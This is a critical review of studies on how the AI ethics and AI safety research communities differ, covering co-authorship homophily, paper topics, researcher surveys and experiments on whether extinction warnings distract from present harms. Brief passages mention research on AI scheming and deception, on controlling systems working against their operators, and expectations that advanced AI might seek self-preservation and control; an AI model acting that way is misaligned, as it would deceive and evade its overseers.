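| Papers in the two fields | 6,442, out of 102,329 | 3,555 | 6,408, out of 69,290 |
| What "safety" covers | Alignment, robustness, all explainability | Anything from noisy data to catastrophe | Misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems |
| How they chose papers | Keywords, then a language model | Ethics: two conferences. Safety: database searches and laboratories' websites | A language model, in two stages |
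| Preprints | Left out | Included for safety | Left out |

These studies define safety so differently that they partly describe different people. Silva and Oduro based their definition on companies' frontier safety frameworks and put work on the reliability of ordinary models in a separate category. They looked up 4,317 papers from Roytburg and Miller's study in their own data. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety, 27% were still safety under the narrower definition, while 31% became reliability research, 32% general machine learning and 10% ethics. Agreement was much higher on ethics, where 81% of the papers kept their label.

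Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also use a broad definition of safety. They built their collection of safety papers on *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), their earlier review of 383 papers. For that review, they searched for AI research containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group of papers in it dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, which few people on either side of the dispute over extinction argue about.

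The boundary between the fields differs in other counts. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, count discrimination and factual errors as AI safety topics, and found that safety made up about 12% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025. Silva and Oduro's figures for that year, 6.4% for safety and 6.0% for ethics, add up to about the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* treats fairness, privacy and safety as parts of one subject, "responsible AI". The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, an online tally, lists 11,829 articles by American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Silva and Oduro found 900 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 at the ten conferences they studied.

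Errors by the language models matter less than these differences, but they aren't negligible. Researchers usually check a classifier with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the judges agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat the work on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether a paper belonged to either field, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed on 85% about whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper to keep it in the study, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed this test and the models would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. One of the researchers then judged the 131 disputed labels and sided with the original model on 96. This check can't catch mistakes that both models make.

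Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two human judges, but this appears to be the share of papers on which the judges agreed (111 of 120). Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it would be lower.

### Homophily and the claim of a schism

Roytburg and Miller argue that a "schism" divides the two fields. Their main evidence is homophily, the share of co-authorship ties that join members of the same group.

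Suppose three safety researchers, Ana, Ben and Cal, have each written papers with the other two. Three ethics researchers, Dee, Eve and Fay, have done the same, and Cal has also written a paper with Dee. Six of the network's seven ties are within a group, so its homophily is 6/7, or 86%. For comparison, randomly shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the six people would give an average homophily of 6/15, or 40%, because six of the 15 possible pairs are within a group. With two large groups of equal size, the average would be about 50%.

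Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1%, well above chance. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's own data contradict the word "exclusively". They scored each author by how many safety and ethics keywords appeared in that author's papers. Of the 4,564 authors, 27% had only safety keywords, 22% had only ethics keywords and 51% were "mixed". A purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. A network of only pure authors would have 100% homophily. They must therefore have put mixed authors on one side or the other.

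Their other percentages point the same way. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties stay within safety and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stay within ethics. For every 100 ties between safety researchers, that implies 36 ties across the divide and 77 between ethics researchers. Overall homophily is then

(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

which exactly matches the published figure and leaves no room for a third group. So someone who has written two papers on robustness and one on fairness probably counts as a safety researcher, and her work with similar people counts as evidence of a schism.

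A single paper could make its author mixed if it used both "explainability", which the keyword lists put under safety, and "transparency", which they put under ethics. But only 9.5% of papers were mixed. If those papers were spread at random, someone who had written three papers would have a 26% chance of having at least one mixed paper. The share of mixed authors was much higher, which suggests that many people had published separate papers in both fields.

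The method also creates some homophily by itself, because it labels authors according to papers they wrote together. Suppose every author writes three papers, a coin toss decides the field of each paper, and each author gets the label of the majority. Take two people who share one paper, on safety. Each has a 75% chance of writing at least one more safety paper and so getting the safety label. The chance that both end up with the same label is

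0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

or 62.5%, even though nobody in this example prefers one field to the other. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels, which would give about 50% here, so their test does not remove the effect. A comparison with two uncontroversial specialisms, such as computer vision and speech recognition, would help to show whether 83.1% is unusual.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields are fragile because they depend on very few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when the labels are shuffled, the same 1% still lie on 52.9%. Most of the concentration arises because a few prolific people connect the whole network, whatever they study. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero in both the original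 and shuffled networks.

The best evidence that the two fields are separate comes from counting the coauthorship links between researchers. Five or fewer links connect 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. However, the figures for pairs within each field make it less clear that the fields are two closed camps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
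|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between within-field and cross-field pairs is no longer statistically significant. Ethics looks more like a collection of small groups than a single camp, and safety researchers provide some of the links between them. The two fields are somewhat separate, but "schism" is too strong a word because half of the regular authors in the network have used the vocabulary of both.

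Leaving out preprints may have skewed this result in either direction. Roytburg and Miller excluded them because nobody had reviewed them and because many later appear as conference papers, so including both would count the same work twice. But much of the safety research closest to the dispute over extinction comes from laboratories that publish on their own websites. If those researchers seldom work with ethics researchers, the two fields are more separate than the conference papers suggest.

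### Four modes of engagement

Working in separate teams would matter less if researchers read and responded to one another's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discusses the other field's positions and on how far it combines the concerns of both. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high, and sorted the papers into four "modes of engagement" according to whether each score was high or low.

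| Mode | Discusses the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Overall, 95.4% of papers fall under disengagement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the substance of the tensions between the fields. They told the language model to give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field as a field, even if the two fields share its topic, and did not ask it to look for refusal. A paper on why a face-matching program makes more mistakes with darker skin therefore counts as disengaged unless it also discusses AI safety.

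The 95.4% figure mostly measures specialisation, so it is a poor test of whether researchers are refusing to engage with the other field. Papers on asthma rarely discuss the priorities of cancer research, but this doesn't show that asthma specialists are avoiding the subject. A researcher who keeps to one problem may have read the other field's work, agreed with it and found no reason to mention it. The broad definition of safety makes the figure even harder to interpret, because it includes papers on topics such as wrongly labelled data, which have no obvious reason to take a position on AI ethics.

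About 75% of AI ethics papers and 60% of AI safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest do so only in passing.

A search for real disengagement would look at papers to which the other field's findings are relevant. Silva and Oduro's data include several papers from 2020 to 2025 that are a good place to start. They found that filters for toxic language, training to make models less toxic, or alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of techniques meant to make models safer, but the researchers framed and published their findings as ethics. A safety researcher who proposes a new filter and ignores these findings leaves out evidence about whether the filter works.

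Open conflict between the two fields is prominent in newspapers and interviews but rare in research papers. Only 32 of more than 3,500 papers fall under radical confrontation, 26 from ethics and six from safety. Some of the ethics papers argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others make the distraction argument. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that ethics researchers are more hostile. Ethics conferences normally include criticism of a technology's assumptions, while safety researchers do much of their arguing on internet forums that the study did not cover.

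Papers that engage with the other field often discuss whose values an AI system should follow. Around a third of the papers in the bridging and confrontation groups deal with moral reasoning, and a similar share with reward models, which score a system's answers during training. Each topic appears in about 10% of disengaged papers. Researchers in the bridging group might use a safety technique to teach a model the values of several communities, and those in the confrontation group might reply that no single training target can represent people who disagree. None of the 59 bridging papers is about making models robust against attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers.

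The language model's scores are uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their scores when the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are not an independent check, because the two researchers had by then seen the model's answers.

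Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the language of titles and abstracts by computer and found that the two fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. This could mean that the fields' interests are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that it could also be because researchers in both fields now write with the same AI tools.

### What safety papers are about

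Critics often describe AI safety as a field preoccupied with distant catastrophes. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers gives a different picture. Of 2,182 safety papers, 35% are about interpretability, 19% about red-teaming and 18% about alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, have one of the catastrophic risks that feature in the field's public warnings as their main subject:

- 14 on scheming and deception by AI systems;
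- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities;
- two on controlling systems that may be working against their operators;
- one on biological risk.

These counts weaken both the criticism that safety researchers spend their time on science fiction and the view that the field's rapid growth is a sign that many people now work directly on preventing catastrophe.

The figure of 28 papers underestimates the relevant work because Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to one main subject. A paper on interpretability does not count even if its author wants to detect deception in future systems. Another 113 papers study how people can supervise systems that are hard to check, and 37 study the theory of agents and their goals. Adding these brings the total to 178, or about 8%. Preprints matter most here, because companies and government institutes release many of their tests for dangerous capabilities as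 their own reports. A report like AISI's on Mythos 5 would not count.

The safety papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied include preprints from laboratories, while the ethics papers all come from two peer-reviewed conferences. A difference between the two sets could therefore reflect a difference between laboratories and conferences rather than between the fields.

Silva and Oduro found that about 11% of safety abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts. A single sentence was enough to count, but they told the language model not to count "harmful content" in general or catastrophic risk alone. An abstract that warned only of human extinction would therefore not count. They also define ethics as research on harms to people and groups, which makes a high ethics figure likely, so part of the gap comes from the definitions.

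Within AI safety, the share of abstracts that mention harm to people stayed near 11% while the number of papers grew more than thirtyfold. That share ranges from 2% of abstracts on interpretability to 46% of those on auditing, and 37% of all safety abstracts describe no harm at all. Many safety papers are about how models work, and a reader could use them to prevent discrimination, a cyberattack or a catastrophe.

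The two fields also use different evidence. Nearly 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Only 10.5% of ethics papers study human subjects, but that compares with about 1% of safety papers, and even fewer safety papers examine a system in use. Interviews and fieldwork, for which AI ethics is known, make up a small part of what the field publishes at these conferences.

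Only eight of the 2,182 abstracts from safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro interpret this through the work of Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who argues that Western thought treats white, middle-class people as if they represented all of humanity. In Silva and Oduro's view, whether researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it.

The count shows that race is largely absent from safety papers more clearly than it shows why. Silva and Oduro's rules usually classify work on social bias as ethics, which they acknowledge partly determines the result. They therefore checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, in either field, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety. That supports the claim that researchers treat racial harm as a separate subject. But about nine in ten safety abstracts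 mention no harm to any social group, so the absence of racial harm from them does not show why researchers leave it out. A smaller set of 91 papers, which test models for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour, is better evidence. That category explicitly includes biased and unfair answers, yet none of the papers makes race a substantial topic.

### Whether safety research crowded out ethics research

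Silva and Oduro's yearly totals provide the most direct test of whether safety research has displaced ethics research in publications.

| Conference papers | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Neither | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) | 2.7 times |
| All | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, though ethics also grew, both in number of papers and as a share of all papers at the conferences. Safety's share rose as the share of papers in neither field fell. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a separate count at three machine-learning conferences, also found a very steep rise in safety's share, especially between 2023 and 2024.

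If the large machine-learning and language conferences were replacing ethics papers with safety papers, the totals might not show it, because growth at specialist ethics conferences could make up for the loss. In a chart caption, Silva and Oduro write that ethics "fell to 4.2%" of papers at these mainstream conferences in 2025, when safety reached 6.4%.

Their counts can be used to make a rough estimate of ethics' share of mainstream papers in 2020. The two ethics conferences then running published 138 papers that year. Over the whole period, about 85% of papers at such conferences counted as ethics. If the same was true in 2020, about 117 of that year's 318 ethics papers appeared there. The other 201 made up 3.0% of the 6,808 mainstream papers. By the same method, ethics averaged 4.2% of mainstream papers from 2021 to 2024. Its share in 2025 was therefore higher than in 2020 and about the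 same as the 2021 to 2024 average. It may have fallen from a peak in one of those years, but the counts do not show a general decline.

Ethics might have grown even faster without the boom in safety, which would be a weaker form of crowding out. Researchers could look for this by checking whether people who published on fairness before 2023 later switched to safety. Roytburg and Miller's mixed authors would be a natural group to study. Rejected papers would also be useful, since published papers cannot show whether ethics researchers submitted less work or reviewers rejected more of it.

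The mix of topics in conference ethics papers doesn't suggest much displacement either. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22% throughout the period. Few ethics papers address some of the harms that critics of the AI companies discuss most. Over six years, 58 were mainly about labour and data work, and 27 about surveillance and policing. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, which is easier to study mathematically than the working conditions of people who label data.

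Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar gap in the study of what AI does to its users' minds. Only ten of about 18,000 papers at leading conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none was about the loss of skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers, customers dislike or testers can easily recognise in text, and that academics follow the companies. They present these reasons as impressions, but the same reasons would also explain why so few conference papers deal with data workers. None of the reasons involves competition from research on extinction. In 2025, even after both fields had grown, there were seven papers on other subjects for every one on safety or ethics.

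## What AI researchers say in surveys and interviews

In surveys and interviews, AI researchers can say what they wanted to work on, what they fear, and which projects they dropped for lack of funding, whereas counts of papers show only what they published. The answers vary a great deal with who replies and how the question is worded.

### Preferences about AGI

Critics of the AGI goal have cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) quotes the survey's findings that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over "the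 direct pursuit of AGI", and that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Salvaggio, a co-author of the paper on the six traps of pursuing AGI, takes the 77% as a sign that most experts would put better-defined goals first. The survey's wording makes this weak evidence, because hardly anyone would say they preferred an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and an OpenAI employee could reply that the company is trying to build AGI with an acceptable one. Other answers in the survey are more informative. TechSpot reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place, and that 82% wanted public ownership of any AGI that private organisations developed. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% held both views, which is closer to the critics' complaint about power than to their complaint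 about AGI as a goal.

The number of people behind these figures is uncertain, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. In the chapter on ethics and safety, most of the percentages are whole numbers of 160ths (55.63% is 89 out of 160, and 76.25% is 122), so probably about 160 people answered. News reports such as Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* give the result on scaling as a share of all 475, but the true base may be much smaller. With 160 answers, the margin of error on the 77% would be

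1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 160) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for 475 answers. A large majority remains either way. But neither margin allows for the possibility that people who chose the AGI questions had unusual views about AGI.

The respondents' technical expectations look less plausible now than when AAAI published the report in March 2025. METR's time horizon for the best models has since grown from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. Of the respondents who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules of logic. A general-purpose model has since found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though a symbolic program checked it. Nobody can call the 76% simply right or wrong, because people still disagree about what AGI is, and because "current AI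 approaches" may or may not include the newer training methods behind much of the progress. But the respondents were giving opinions about far weaker systems than today's.

According to Gizmodo, 79% of respondents said that public perceptions of AI's abilities do not match reality. This result doesn't show whether the public overestimates or underestimates AI, since people with either view could agree with the statement. Rodney Brooks, who led the chapter on this topic, blames hype. Henry Kautz, who led the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems and lag a year or two behind them.

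### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, run in the summer of 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted the 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into about 50 categories. Malicious use came up in 11% of answers, other misuse in 10%, misinformation in 9% and jobs in 7%. Existential risk came up in 3%.

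O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. It does show that extinction isn't the first worry that comes to mind for most researchers. But bias, a central subject of AI ethics, came up in only 4.5% of answers and environmental harm in 1.3%, because the question allowed only one worry and answers were spread over many categories. Some fears close to existential risk were also counted separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these brings the total to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories.

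Surveys that ask for probabilities give a very different impression. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran that survey, and that it treated researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. The objection is fair, but the two results do not conflict. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Every respondent has to consider extinction when asked for its probability, but someone asked to name one worry leaves out the rest.

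The open question also provides a little evidence on the individual form of the distraction hypothesis. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), but they were also more likely to name privacy (5% versus 2%). If taking AGI seriously reduced concern about present harms, one would expect them to be less likely to name privacy. But privacy is only one such harm, and a correlation among researchers is weak evidence of how warnings affect the people who hear them.

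### Why experts disagree

To find the beliefs behind the disagreement, Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control.

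Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read the safety literature.

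A reading experiment might have separated these explanations. Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why machines might pursue the wrong goals;
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about other technologies;
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a *Wired* article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison.

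Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not significantly. Field thinks the lack of a significant change may reflect settled worldviews. It may equally reflect the size of the experiment, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. A short passage also can't give readers much knowledge of a field.

Who replied matters even more. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study, and people interested in the subject had more reason to answer. If people who thought researchers should be concerned were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of 53% would appear as 77% in the results.

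Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, avoided the problem of low response rates by studying what people had already said in public. They used language models to break down the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman interview podcast from 2018 to 2026. For each pair of guests with opposing conclusions, they used the models to look for the premises on which the two arguments first differed. The table gives the main types of disagreement in three debates.

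| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| What is desirable | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure leaves no second chance. New evidence could in principle narrow that disagreement, but it is less likely to settle whether friendship with a chatbot counts as friendship.

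The method has limits that matter for the wider dispute. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer 43% of the premises about what is desirable. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 reconstructed arguments, which is reassuring. The sample is also limited, because one host chose all the guests. More importantly, Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists on one topic at a time, so they could not detect disagreements about priorities between topics, such as a critic's view that wage theft deserves more attention than extinction. The small role of values in the first column therefore doesn't show that AI ethics and AI safety share the same values.

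### Forecasts by panels and company staff

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, gives the panel's estimates of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

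The dates are so late partly because AI must meet the standard in every occupation. If AI had a 99% chance of meeting it in each of 100 occupations by some year, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of meeting it in all of them (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). In reality the chances are not independent, but a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay the milestone. The late dates therefore don't mean that the panel expects AI to have only modest effects until mid-century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters both thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050.

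In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a much higher probability of extinction than general forecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later examined 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, which had answers by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so past accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group.

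The Forecasting Research Institute's experience also shows how easily a survey question can go wrong. An early wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match. That share is not the probability that the scenario will happen. A forecaster who is certain that progress will fall between two scenarios might expect the panel to split 70 to 30, which could look like doubt about the outcome. The institute revised its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error in how it had presented the answers.

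People who build AI expect more from it than most other people do. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its own staff and American adults, and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly over its future. Staff may know something that outsiders don't, since they work with models before release. But people who doubt that AI will achieve much are unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and those who work there have a financial interest in its success. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

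### Forums, funders and advisers

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community recruits people and decides what to believe. They examined four parts of its epistemic culture, or shared way of producing and judging knowledge: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these parts reinforce one another. For example, a student might choose the field on the advice of a careers organisation, learn on a forum which problems matter, win a prize for work on one of them, and later judge other people's work by the same standards. Ideas from effective altruism and longtermism appear in all four parts, and community members bring them into companies, universities and policy organisations.

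Counts of conference papers miss nearly all of this, because it happens mostly through forum posts, prizes and career advice. The account is also a reason to interpret expert surveys carefully. Many of Field's respondents in AI safety probably came through the same fellowship, and when researchers with that shared background agree about catastrophe, their answers are not fully independent. But every discipline, including AI ethics, trains newcomers and rewards work that meets its standards.

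Interviews can also reveal research that never happened. Several people interviewed by Bo and colleagues said that their advisers had discouraged or failed to value studies of human subjects. One student's adviser wanted only to improve test scores "and achieve AGI", so the student fitted other interests into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Someone counting papers would take that thesis as evidence of what the student wanted to study. Cost is another obstacle. One researcher estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI.

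The survey that went with these interviews suggests that the two communities are less divided than their public arguments imply. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one area of research. Respondents rated biased decisions and human extinction as the two most serious of four possible harms, and technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed on severity. Similarly, 56% of AAAI's respondents wanted the ethics and safety communities to coordinate more. However, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two communities together, and people who wanted nothing to do with the other side had little reason to attend. Even there, one interviewee felt that safety dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence".

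### What researchers want and what employers pay for

Most of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought the technology industry has too much influence over the priorities of AI research. Researchers in industry did not always differ much from those in universities. For example, 43% of those in industry and 47% of those in universities said that AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. Large AI companies do not follow this rule, so many industry researchers want a stricter standard than their employers apply.

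Researchers' preferences may therefore be a poor predictor of what the field will do. One AAAI respondent complained that students graduate and do "exactly the opposite of what the world needs". Most new AI PhDs go into industry, yet more than three-quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations. These surveys therefore underrepresent the people whose employers have the most influence over AI.

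None of this work directly tests whether funding for research on extinction has displaced research on present harm. Bo and colleagues found that lack of funding was the second-largest barrier to human research, after lack of time, but researchers can lack funding for many reasons. A better survey would ask researchers in both communities which projects they had dropped since 2022, which funders had turned them down, and what those funders had supported instead.

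## Experiments on how the public responds to warnings

Researchers can test the individual form of the distraction hypothesis directly by showing some people warnings about extinction and checking whether they worry less about present harms than people who did not see them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online with 10,800 people.

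### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about AI's immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

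Participants then rated both kinds of risk. In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi called this measure "capability" but came to suspect that it mixed up a harm's probability with its seriousness. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately, from 1 to 10, how likely a harm was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). In Study 3, in June, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions. Nobody took part in more than one study.

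The warnings had a modest effect, which shows that people took in what they read. In Study 1, people who read about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause it an average of 0.28 points higher than the control group did (β = 0.28). In Study 3, the effect on the same scale was 0.25 points.

If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate risks. The table shows how much those ratings differed from the control group's, with P-values in brackets.

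| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.005) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so the table gives P-values adjusted upwards. Only the increase in Study 1 is clearly significant, and it is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

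### The drop in Study 2

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is harder for Hoes and Gilardi to explain away. Its p-value was below 0.005 before the adjustment and only just above the usual threshold afterwards. The result is also psychologically plausible, because someone who has just read about human extinction might think a biased hiring program less serious by comparison, without thinking it any less likely.

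Study 3 did not repeat the drop. A difference of 0.11 with an unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, which gives a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × 0.15 ≈ 0.29

The true effect in Study 3 was therefore probably between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40. Similar calculations for likelihood and for capability on the ten-point scale also suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. These estimates are better evidence against distraction than the lack of a significant result, which a small or noisy study could also produce.

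Study 3 does not cancel out Study 2, however. If both measured impact with the same precision, their average is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of 0.21, which is compatible with no effect or a small distraction. The two results also differ by more than chance would usually produce. This might be because half the participants in Study 2 were British, or because participants in Study 2 rated one statement about each kind of risk while those in Study 3 rated several. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers can compare the British and American answers.

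The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction fits the results better. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they took the question literally, since few people would consider misinformation as bad as human extinction. Some may have given every serious harm a high score, which would make the impact question a poor way to detect a change in priorities.

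### What five headlines cannot test

The experiments measured a short-term effect on individuals. By February 2024 the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had been public for about eight months, and many people in the control group had probably heard similar warnings. Hoes and Gilardi therefore tested the effect of reading five more headlines, not the effect of months of exposure to such warnings. The control group read nothing, so some of the difference between the groups may come from reading about AI, regardless of what the headlines said.

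Ratings also let participants give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which are closer to real decisions, but their main analysis uses the ratings. An experiment on newspaper readers also can't detect the effects of lobbying, because a minister could move money from discrimination to extinction even if voters remained just as worried about discrimination.

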